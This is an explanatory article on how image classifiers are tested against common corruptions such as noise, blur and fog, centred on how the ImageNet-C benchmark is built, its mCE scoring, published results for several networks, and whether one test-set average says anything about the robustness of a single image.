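# Common corruptions as a test of image classifiers: error over the whole test set and the robustness of single images

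## Test error, corruptions and single test images

Common corruptions are ordinary defects in photographs, such as grain from a sensor in poor light, blur from a moving camera, fog and blockiness from heavy compression. An image classifier, a program that names the object in a picture, can do very well on clean photographs and fail on the same photographs with a little noise added. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test for this weakness, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption, at five strengths each, to a fixed collection of photographs and averages the classifier's errors into a score. Researchers have since extended the method beyond classifiers. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, under 133 configurations of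 image alteration.

An average of this kind describes a whole set of images, but people who rely on a classifier often have a question about a single photograph. Researchers disagree about how relevant the average is to that question. The disagreement is hard to follow without a few terms.

### Labels, ImageNet and top-1 error

A classifier of this kind has a fixed list of classes. For each image, it computes one number per class, and a final step, the softmax, rescales these numbers so that they sum to one. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) describes the results as the network's probability, or confidence, for each class. The prediction is the class with the highest value. A standard classifier always predicts one of its classes, even for an image of pure static.

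Both the list and the pictures usually come from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Most research uses the part of it used in an annual competition from 2010 onwards. To build the dataset, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the object in question (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Since 2012 the competition has had 1,000 classes, 120 of them breeds of dog. The training set holds 1,281,167 photographs, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and the training procedure adjusts a network's weights by comparing its outputs with their labels. The validation set holds 50,000 other photographs, exactly 50 per class. The organisers keep the labels of a separate test set hidden, so researchers normally measure their classifiers on the validation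 photographs. A sample is one validation photograph together with its correct label.

Top-1 error is the share of samples on which the classifier's highest-ranked class differs from the label. Over all 50,000 photographs, Hendrycks and Dietterich give a top-1 error of 43.5% for AlexNet, the network that won the competition in 2012, and 23.9% for ResNet-50, a later and much deeper one. The ResNet-50 figure amounts to 11,950 photographs. Some of these are not plain mistakes, because a photograph has only one label even when it shows several things. A classifier that answers "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple scores an error if the label is "strawberry". For this reason the competition came to rely on top-5 error, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the five highest-ranked classes. Some of the early work on corruptions uses it too.

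### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A corruption is a change to an image that the tester chooses without regard to the classifier. Gaussian noise, for example, adds a small random number to every pixel, whichever network is being tested. In Dodge and Karam's 2016 paper, VGG-16, a large network of the time, correctly labelled a photograph of a Persian cat. It labelled the photograph a toy poodle after slight blurring and a chow-chow after some noise was added. It still labelled the photograph "Persian cat" under compression or low contrast.

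An adversarial perturbation is computed for one particular network and one particular image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with an image and any wrong label, and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They measured the size of the change by the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact answer is generally too hard to compute, so they approximated it with an optimisation routine. The routine succeeded on every sample they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call such changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

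Random noise causes far fewer errors than perturbations computed for a particular network. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations for a network that they had trained to read handwritten digits. An average change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it fail on every training image. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Perturbations computed for one digit network also misled others, on 2% to 87% of the images depending on the pair. Computing them still requires a network, whereas corruptions are model-agnostic, as Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) put it in their survey, *Larger is not Better*.

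Average-case robustness is how often a classifier is correct when corruptions occur as frequently as they do in ordinary use. Worst-case robustness is whether it stays correct under the most harmful perturbation within a stated budget, such as a limit on how much any pixel may change. Dodge and Karam chose to study blur and noise because they thought carefully computed perturbations were unlikely to occur in practice. That is reasonable for a wildlife camera but less so for a filter that blocks forbidden images, since some users want the filter to fail.

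### A set of images and a single image

Suppose a tester adds fog at five densities to each of five photographs, and the classifier mislabels five of the 25 foggy images, an error of 20%. All five errors may come from one photograph, such as a white boat on a grey sea, which the classifier gets wrong at every density while labelling the other four photographs correctly throughout. Or it may get each photograph wrong once, in the thickest fog. The error is 20% in both cases, so we can't tell from it which happened, though the difference matters to someone who needs the classifier to recognise the boat.

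A robustness claim can be about a single image, such as "the classifier still recognises this photograph under any fog up to density 0.4". *DeepCert* (2021), a method for checking classifiers against haze, blur and contrast changes, uses a simple density scale for a uniform haze colour laid over the image. At density 0 the image is unchanged, and at density 1 only the haze colour remains. The claim covers every density from 0 to 0.4, and testing a few densities cannot establish it, because a classifier that succeeds at 0.2 and 0.4 may still fail at 0.3.

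Showing that no perturbation within a given range changes the classifier's answer on an image requires a proof. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports such proofs. For 1,145 test images that the classifier had labelled correctly, a verification program searched a given range of changes in noise and brightness, or in contrast, for one that would alter the answer. For each image it either found such a change, showed that none existed, or ran out of time. On noise and brightness, it finished for 1,097 images. The classifier was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. The results are percentages, as average test error is, but each image counts only if the program has covered a whole range of perturbations for it.

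Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, call this property of a single input local robustness. Their example is a photograph of a car that the classifier should still label as a car under every rotation of up to five degrees. The literature often combines worst-case testing with single images, but each can be used without the other. A tester can measure the average case for a single photograph by adding a hundred random fog patterns to it, one at a time, and counting how often the classifier is right. A tester can also measure the worst case over a set by counting the images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget, as in the runway work.

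### Noise and blur before 2019

By the mid-2010s the best networks matched or beat people on clean ImageNet photographs, but Dodge and Karam's 2016 study showed that high accuracy on clean images did not guarantee high accuracy on degraded ones. They distorted 10,000 validation images in five ways at increasing strengths and tested four networks on them. Compression had little effect on accuracy until the quality was very low, and reduced contrast had a fairly small effect. Blur and noise reduced accuracy in all four networks. Near the top of the noise range average accuracy fell below 20%, although Dodge and Karam thought people would still recognise the pictures easily.

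Two groups then tested people as well. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) showed laboratory observers pictures from 16 everyday categories for a fifth of a second each. Light random noise cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89.91% to 44.02% and AlexNet's from 70.00% to 19.29%. There were only five observers, and their accuracy fell from 80.50% to 75.13%. The noisy pictures evidently still held enough information to identify the object, but the networks failed to use it.

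Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, had 15 online subjects tell apart ten breeds of dog under blur and noise. The subjects again did better than the networks, even after the networks had extra training on distorted images. The procedure worked image by image. Subjects saw each picture at its most distorted first, then at milder levels until they got it right, and Dodge and Karam assumed that they would also have been right at all milder levels. They tested the networks in the same way. Under heavy distortion, some pictures were easy for both people and VGG-16, some were hard for both, and others were easy only for people or only for VGG-16. Dodge and Karam had 200 test photographs and did not emphasize this result, but it was an early sign that the same amount of noise makes some images much harder to recognize than others.

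Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, came closer to scoring each image. They tested Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels any picture a customer uploads, by adding impulse noise, which turns randomly chosen pixel values fully dark or fully bright. They started with 5% of the values and raised the amount in steps of 5% until the service returned completely different labels. For 100 ImageNet photographs, this took 14.25% on average, and 35% was enough for every one. The noise was random, so by the definition above it was a corruption. However, the amount depended on the classifier's answers to each image, and Hosseini and colleagues regarded the result as an attack. Their measure detects changed labels rather than errors, and the 5% steps make it coarse. Applying a simple noise filter first restored most of the original labels.

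Training a classifier on corrupted images can make it more accurate on the same corruption. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) briefly fine-tuned VGG-16 on a mixture of sharp and defocus-blurred images. Top-5 accuracy under the heaviest defocus rose from 60.97% to 87.01%, with almost no loss of accuracy on sharp images. The benefit carried over only partly to other kinds of blur. Accuracy under camera shake rose from 69.02% to 80.78%, but accuracy under horizontal motion blur fell from 83.32% to 80.66%.

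Training a network on noise hardly improved its performance on blur, or the reverse. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) scored each network by the area under its accuracy curve as the distortion grew, so higher is better. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, extra training on noise raised the noise score from 0.34 to 0.54, while the blur score went from 0.20 to 0.19. Extra training on blur doubled the blur score to 0.40 but raised the noise score only from 0.34 to 0.37.

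Networks trained on one kind of noise can fail on another that looks much the same to a person. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch on distorted images and found that each one beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (also called impulse noise) performed at about chance level on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed bounds, and the reverse was also true. Training on many distortions at once did not solve the problem. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noises got 11 to 14% right on the missing one, compared with about 6% for guessing among the 16 categories and above 70% for a network trained on that noise. Good accuracy on a corruption seen in training is therefore weak evidence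 of good accuracy on unseen corruptions, except perhaps when the two are as closely related as defocus and camera shake.

Nobody could compare these findings directly, because the groups used different measures and chose their own strengths of noise and blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues reported top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, Dodge and Karam reported an area under a curve on smaller collections, Geirhos and colleagues measured accuracy over 16 categories, and Hosseini and colleagues measured the noise level at which a commercial service changed its answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who discuss most of this work, wanted a common dataset partly to stop researchers from changing the criteria for success and picking out favourable results. They asked researchers not to train on its corruptions.

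## How ImageNet-C is built and scored

ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for each of 15 types of corruption and applied each one at five strengths to every photograph, which produced 3.75 million images. Classifiers are tested on all 75 versions of each photograph, and the correct answer is always the label of the clean original, however little of the object remains visible.

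Each combination of one corruption type and one severity is a setting. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers a version of the dataset with each setting stored separately. Every setting has 50,000 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each with its label and a file name. A tester can therefore follow one photograph through all 75 settings, although the standard scores do not use this.

### The 15 corruptions

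Three of the corruptions are types of noise, four are types of blur, four are in a weather group and four are in a group called digital. The table lists what each one imitates and how its strength changes from severity 1 to severity 5. The strengths come from YAMLE, a machine-learning package that contains an adapted copy of the original code. *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022), whose experiments reuse the original code, lists the same values for the five corruptions it covers. Pixel values run from 0 (fully dark) to 1 (fully bright).

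| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | Strength, from severity 1 to severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Grain in poor light | Standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Uneven arrival of light particles | Count scale from 60 down to 3 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | From 3% to 27% of values replaced |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | Radius from 3 to 10 pixels |
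| Blur | Frosted glass blur | A frosted window or panel | Pixels swapped over a distance of up to 1, rising to 4 |
| Blur | Motion blur | A camera moving quickly | Spread from 3 to 15 pixels |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards the object | Average of copies enlarged by up to 10%, rising to 30% |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | Flakes, plus a whitened copy mixed in at 20%, rising to 45% |
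| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | Weight of the ice picture from 0.4 to 0.75 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | Weight of the fog pattern from 1.5 to 3 |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | From 0.1 to 0.5 added to the brightness |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting conditions and the object's colour | From 40% down to 5% of the contrast kept |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Small regions stretched or squeezed | Several parameters with no single scale |
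| Digital | Pixelation | An enlarged low-resolution picture | Shrunk to 60%, then 25%, of its width and enlarged again |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Heavy file compression | Quality from 25 down to 7 |

For Gaussian noise, the program adds a separate random number to each of the three colour values of each pixel, or 150,528 numbers per picture. The numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero. On a colour scale of 0 to 1, their standard deviation, which is roughly their typical size, is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at the five severities. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is about 20 at severity 1 and 97 at severity 5. The program then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. At severity 5 this changes about 19% of the values in a mid-grey area, so the noise destroys some information as well as hiding it.

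Shot noise depends on how bright the picture is. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a new network design on the benchmark's three kinds of noise, gives the formula. The program multiplies a pixel value by a scale *c*, draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with that mean, and divides the count by *c*. (A Poisson distribution describes how many independent events, such as arrivals of light particles, occur in a fixed time.) At severity 1 the scale is 60, so a fully bright value gives a count of about 60 and changes little. At severity 5 the scale is 3, and every value becomes 0, one third, two thirds or 1. Black areas stay black at every severity, because a mean of zero always gives a count of zero.

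Impulse noise treats the three colour values of a pixel separately, so it produces coloured specks. At the five severities, it turns 3%, 6%, 9%, 17% and 27% of the values fully dark or fully bright. On average, Hosseini and colleagues needed a share between those of severities 3 and 4 to change Cloud Vision's answers.

To add fog, the program first generates a cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from a coarse grid and repeatedly fills in the midpoints. Each new point gets the average of its neighbours plus a random shift, and the shifts shrink from round to round. The program then multiplies the cloud by a weight, adds it to the photograph, and rescales the sum to fit the range of pixel values. For a photograph whose brightest value is 1, the rescaling leaves 40% of the original contrast at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. The higher severities also have patchier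 clouds, because the random shifts shrink more slowly.

Real conditions vary more widely than the corruption programs do. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that contrast can be high or low, but their contrast corruption only lowers it, by moving every pixel towards the photograph's average colour. The brightness corruption only adds light, and none of the 15 types simply darkens a photograph. A good score is therefore evidence about the noise that dim pictures often have, but not about the dimness itself.

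Each severity level is a position in a list of presets and has no unit. For some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, a single parameter increases steadily with severity. By contrast, elastic transformation at severities 1 and 2 mainly skews the whole image, shifting its reference points by up to 10% and 20% of the image's width. At severities 3 to 5 those shifts are at most 2%, and fine local distortion increases instead. The presets also differ between versions of the benchmark. In CIFAR-10-C, which uses 32 by 32 pixel images, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.10, less than at severity 2 in ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that results on such small images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

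### The same severity with different random draws

ImageNet-C applies each corruption at a given severity with the same parameters to every photograph. The function in *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a Python package on PyPI, takes a picture, the name of a corruption and a whole number for the severity, but no information about what the picture shows. At severity 3, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.18 for both a close-up of a zebra and a photograph of a small boat on a grey sea. The same setting may still hide much more of one photograph than of another.

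The random part of a corruption can differ between photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted this variation because real corruptions also vary at a fixed intensity. For example, they gave each photograph its own fog cloud. In the code, nine of the 15 types involve a random draw: the three kinds of noise, frosted glass blur, motion blur, snow, frost, fog and elastic transformation. Motion blur takes a random direction between -45 and 45 degrees, while its length stays the same. Frost uses a random part of one of five pictures of ice. The other six types, which are defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, have no random element.

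ImageNet-C contains one random draw of the corruption for each photograph and setting. A classifier that mislabels a photograph in fog at severity 2 might have labelled it correctly under a different fog pattern of the same density, but the dataset has no second pattern to test this. Having only one draw hardly affects the error on a whole setting, because lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel out over 50,000 photographs, but it matters a good deal for a claim about one photograph.

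### Saved files and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files. An ImageNet-C photograph with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight JPEG damage, which affects some classifiers more than the noise does.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed that the compression of ImageNet-C's released files can lower a classifier's accuracy. They tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they had trained on noisy photographs. It labelled 57% of the pictures correctly when they computed Gaussian noise of severity 5 in memory and passed the pictures straight to the network, but 10% on the released files for the same setting. In one example, the network recognised a space shuttle with 99% confidence but called the compressed version of the picture a submarine,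 although the two are difficult for a person to tell apart.

The compression also changes how useful a training method appears. When Ford and colleagues applied Gaussian noise in memory, training on noise raised Inception v3's accuracy on it from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over the five severities. On the released files, the same training raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. This fits the earlier result of Geirhos and colleagues, whose networks learned one kind of noise and failed on another that looked much the same. The compression also lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on defocus blur, from 40.3% in memory to 31.1% on the files.

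Anyone comparing two scores has to know how each tester produced the pictures. The project's README, which appears on Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness* page, strongly recommends the saved files, because everyone then tests on the same pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) counts a corruption computed in memory and the same corruption read from disk as different types, so 18 corruptions appear twice in its list of 38. TensorFlow fixes the random draws so its version always comes out the same, but its developers have had to correct the order of cropping and resizing and the way the files are encoded.

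### The rule against training on the test corruptions

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions that are new to it. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people handle new corruptions easily, for example when they see a new Instagram filter. A network trained on the 75 settings would get a score that overstates its robustness to other corruptions.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of the paper, wrote that a network should not train on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages such training and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Both versions allow any additional training data, and the later one explicitly permits other distortions, such as uniform noise, along with ordinary cropping and mirroring. Researchers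 who need corrupted pictures while developing a method can use four extra types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

It is not always clear what counts as training on the test. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) describes a ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, which is not one of the five test strengths, although Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruption types. A second network was trained on exactly the five test strengths. Because of this overlap, the paper reports results both on the full benchmark and on the blur, weather and digital types alone, and finds that noise training helps on those types too. Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of their overall averages for noise-trained networks. Both solutions are reasonable, but a score over 14 or 12 types is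 not comparable with one over all 15.

### Corruption error and mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average performance on corrupted images, with each corruption weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. They had no measurements of how often real photographs contain snow or bit errors. ImageNet-C gives equal weight to the five severities of each corruption type and to the 15 types.

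Scoring starts with 76 error rates: the top-1 error on the clean validation set, and the top-1 error on each of the 75 corrupted copies. Let *E* with the subscripts *s* and *c* be the classifier's error at severity *s* of corruption *c*. The corruption error, or CE, for that type is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over the 15 types:

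$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

Researchers usually write both scores as percentages. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition. Lower is better, and a score above 100 means more errors than AlexNet. Each *E* is a count of errors over the whole validation set, so the first step of the calculation discards which photographs the classifier got wrong.

The score divides a classifier's error on each corruption type by AlexNet's error on that type, because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five severities, is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. In a plain average the hard types would dominate, and a classifier that halved its errors on brightness would improve its score only slightly. Dividing by AlexNet's error gives the fraction of AlexNet's errors that remains on each type.

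Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives the corruption types different weights. One percentage point of error on brightness adds 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one point on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE becomes the average corrupted error, the plain average over all the corrupted copies. Any baseline puts the types on a common scale, but the choice can change which of two close classifiers scores better. Suppose there were only two types, brightness and impulse noise. Classifier A has errors of 30% and 80%, and classifier B has errors of 34% and 75%. B has the lower plain average, 54.5% against 55%, but A has the lower mCE after division by AlexNet's errors, 69.9 against 70.7.

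For ResNet-50 the 15 corruption errors are:

| Group | Corruption errors of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | Defocus 75, glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | Snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | Contrast 71, elastic 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 |

The fifteen rounded corruption errors add up to 1,153, which gives an average of 76.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 76.7 because they averaged the exact values before rounding. Rounding each entry to a whole number can move the average by up to half a point.

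ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so it is not the percentage of corrupted images that ResNet-50 mislabels. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's average error on that type gives ResNet-50's own error, which is about 71% on Gaussian noise and 32% on brightness. Averaged over all 15 types, ResNet-50's error is about 61%, against 78.9% for AlexNet.

### Relative mCE

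A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it is good at recognising objects, corrupted or not. To measure how much a classifier gets worse under corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract its clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of these 15 values. The clean error is subtracted from every term in each sum, although the published formula has no brackets after the summation signs to show this. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's average error is about 70.9%, which is 47.0 points above its clean error, and AlexNet's is 88.6%, which is 45.1 points above its clean error. The ratio of these rises is 104%, which matches the published table. Subtracting the clean error only once from each sum would give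 about 83%.

On elastic transformation, ResNet-50 does better than AlexNet by CE but worse by relative CE. Its CE is 85 because its error is about 55%, compared with 64.6% for AlexNet. Its relative CE is 146 because its error rises by about 31 points from the clean level, while AlexNet's rises by only 21.

Clean error and corruption error can also rank two modern networks differently. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers directly, has a clean error of 25.6%, against 23.9% for ResNet-50, a difference of about 850 photographs in the validation set. Its mCE is lower, at 73.4 against 76.7, and so is its relative mCE, at 92.8 against 105.0. The relative score is lower both because DenseNet-121 makes fewer errors on corrupted pictures and because it starts from a higher clean error. ResNet-50 would therefore be the better choice for clean studio photographs,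 and DenseNet-121 for pictures with the benchmark's corruptions.

Relative mCE alone is not enough to choose a classifier. A program that guesses at random among the 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9% on both clean and corrupted pictures, so its relative mCE is 0, which would be a perfect result, but its mCE would be about 129.

Small differences in mCE also need to be read with caution. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, one research group's ordinary ResNet-50 had an mCE of 80.6, while the benchmark's own ResNet-50 has 76.7. This 3.9-point gap between two networks of the same design is larger than the 3.3-point gap between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. A comparison is safer when one group has trained and tested both networks in the same way.

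### The results of 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored several well-known networks, all trained on clean ImageNet photographs. The VGG and ResNet networks came after AlexNet. SqueezeNet is very small and about as accurate as AlexNet on clean images. "BN" stands for batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values inside a network during training.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
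|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 + BN | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

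From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, while the relative mCE rose slightly, from 100 to 105. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the better mCE scores came mostly from better accuracy, and that corruption robustness itself had barely changed. They wrote that classifiers called "superhuman" on clean photographs were "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted ones. The DenseNet and ResNeXt networks were already exceptions to this trend. They scored well below 100 on the relative mCE, and the larger version of each did better than the smaller one. By 2022, the README listed a specially trained ResNet-50 with an mCE of 53.6.

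The finding also depends on measuring the decline in percentage points. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean photographs correctly, so it can't lose more than 56.5 points, and on impulse noise it comes close to losing them all. ResNet-50 can lose more because it classifies 76.1% correctly. Robustness improved considerably if it is measured as the share of clean accuracy a network keeps on the corrupted pictures, which by the published figures is about 37% for AlexNet and 51% for ResNet-50. The relative mCE shows that ResNet-50 loses about as many correct answers as AlexNet did, which is a narrower claim than "robustness barely changed".

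Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried to improve ResNet-50 without changing its basic design. Adjusting local contrast in every picture before classification, together with a short period of extra training, lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. Training on a mixture of ordinary photographs and copies redrawn in other visual styles lowered it to 69.3. Removing noise from the pictures before classification raised it to 82.1, even though the program estimated how noisy each picture was so that it would leave clean ones nearly untouched. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, the program smoothed away fine detail even in pictures without noise, which raised error on the other corruptions more than it lowered error on the three kinds of noise.

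## The case for one average over a fixed test set

The mCE is an estimate of the frequency-weighted average that Hendrycks and Dietterich call corruption robustness. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* a photograph, *y* its correct label and *c* a corruption. Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

The inner term is the probability that the classifier still correctly labels a photograph drawn from a population *D* after corruption *c*. The outer term averages this probability over the corruptions *C*, weighted by their real-world frequencies, so corruption robustness is an expected accuracy.

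### Why the average suits a large stream of images

Suppose a company uses ResNet-50 to sort a million photographs a month, of which 70% are clean, 20% are too bright and 10% are grainy from dim light. The network's error rates on the three groups are about 24%, 32% and 71%, averaged over the severities, so it will mislabel about 30% of the photographs, or 300,000 a month. If an employee needs the same few seconds to fix each mistake, the company should choose the classifier with the lowest error, weighted by each group's share of the photographs. Which particular photographs the classifier mislabels doesn't affect that choice.

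The argument for a single average depends on all mistakes being about equally serious. That is plausible when classifying holiday photographs, but much less so when a camera helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway.

*From Code to Field* (2025) makes such a comparison among five networks that diagnose diseases of mango leaves. It uses 19 corruption types and sets the mCE of ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, at 100. LCNN has the lowest mCE. Xception also has a lower mCE than the two ResNets, but its relative CE is above 130 for several types of noise, which means they raise its error over 30% more than they raise ResNet-101's. A grower who photographs leaves in poor light would need to look at the noise results as well as the average.

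### What a fixed set offers

Running the whole benchmark takes 3.75 million predictions, about as many as three passes through the ImageNet training set, and the classifier doesn't need retraining. The tester doesn't need access to the classifier's internals or a separate search for each picture. Every classifier gets the same photographs with the same random draws, so one can't score better than another because it got an easier fog pattern. With 50,000 photographs, the standard error of the error rate on one setting is at most 0.22 percentage points.

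Changing each photograph by a suitable amount would require a rule for what is suitable, such as how much fog can be added to a picture of a small boat before nobody could name the boat. Two laboratories with different rules would get different scores for the same classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose five presets for each corruption type, so people who score classifiers don't have to make this decision themselves.

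The fixed set makes it harder to pick out favourable results, but researchers can still choose which part of it to use. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering what image networks represent, uses only Gaussian noise and shot noise, because these two lowered accuracy consistently. It leaves out severity 5, where the damage "often obscures the target object". *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses severity 5 alone, following earlier work in its field. Both describe their data as ImageNet-C, but they share no setting, so their results can't be compared. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) follows a better practice by giving accuracy over all the available corruption types and switching to the original 15 when it compares its results with published ones.

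### Unknown frequencies and overlapping corruptions

ImageNet-C gives every corruption type equal weight in place of its unknown frequency, so a family's weight depends on how many types it contains. The three kinds of noise make up 20% of the weight in the mCE and the four kinds of blur 27%. A company that knows its own mix of corruptions can use its own weights, as in the example above, if the tester publishes the error for each type, but most readers see only the average.

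Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, tested whether some of the types measure nearly the same ability. For two corruptions *c*₁ and *c*₂, they trained one network on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures with *c*₁, a second on clean pictures and pictures with *c*₂, and a standard one on clean pictures only. The robustness *R* of a network to a corruption is its accuracy on the corrupted pictures divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

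$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the networks trained on *c*₁ and *c*₂. Suppose the standard network keeps 30% of its clean accuracy on shot noise, a network trained on shot noise keeps 90%, and a network trained on Gaussian noise keeps 80%. Training on Gaussian noise then gives 50 of the 60 points that training on shot noise itself gives, a ratio of 0.83. The score averages this ratio with the one for the opposite direction. It is 1 if the two corruptions are the same and 0 if training on either one does nothing for the other.

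Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a tenth of the ImageNet classes and two network designs, which gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly. The corruptions that damage texture, namely noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, also overlapped, but to a lesser degree. ImageNet-C therefore counts some abilities several times.

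To see whether this matters, they split the benchmark into the eight types that overlap most (noise, blur and pixelation) and the other seven, then tested a standard ResNet-50 and four networks trained to resist corruption on each group. SIN+IN adds photographs redrawn in other visual styles to the training set. AugMix blends several altered copies of each photograph, ANT adds noise that a second program learns to make harmful, and DeepAugment distorts pictures inside another image-processing network. The table gives the average CE for each group and the CE for two new corruptions. "Border" paints over the edges of the picture, and "obstruction" covers a square 50 to 120 pixels wide.

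| Network | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

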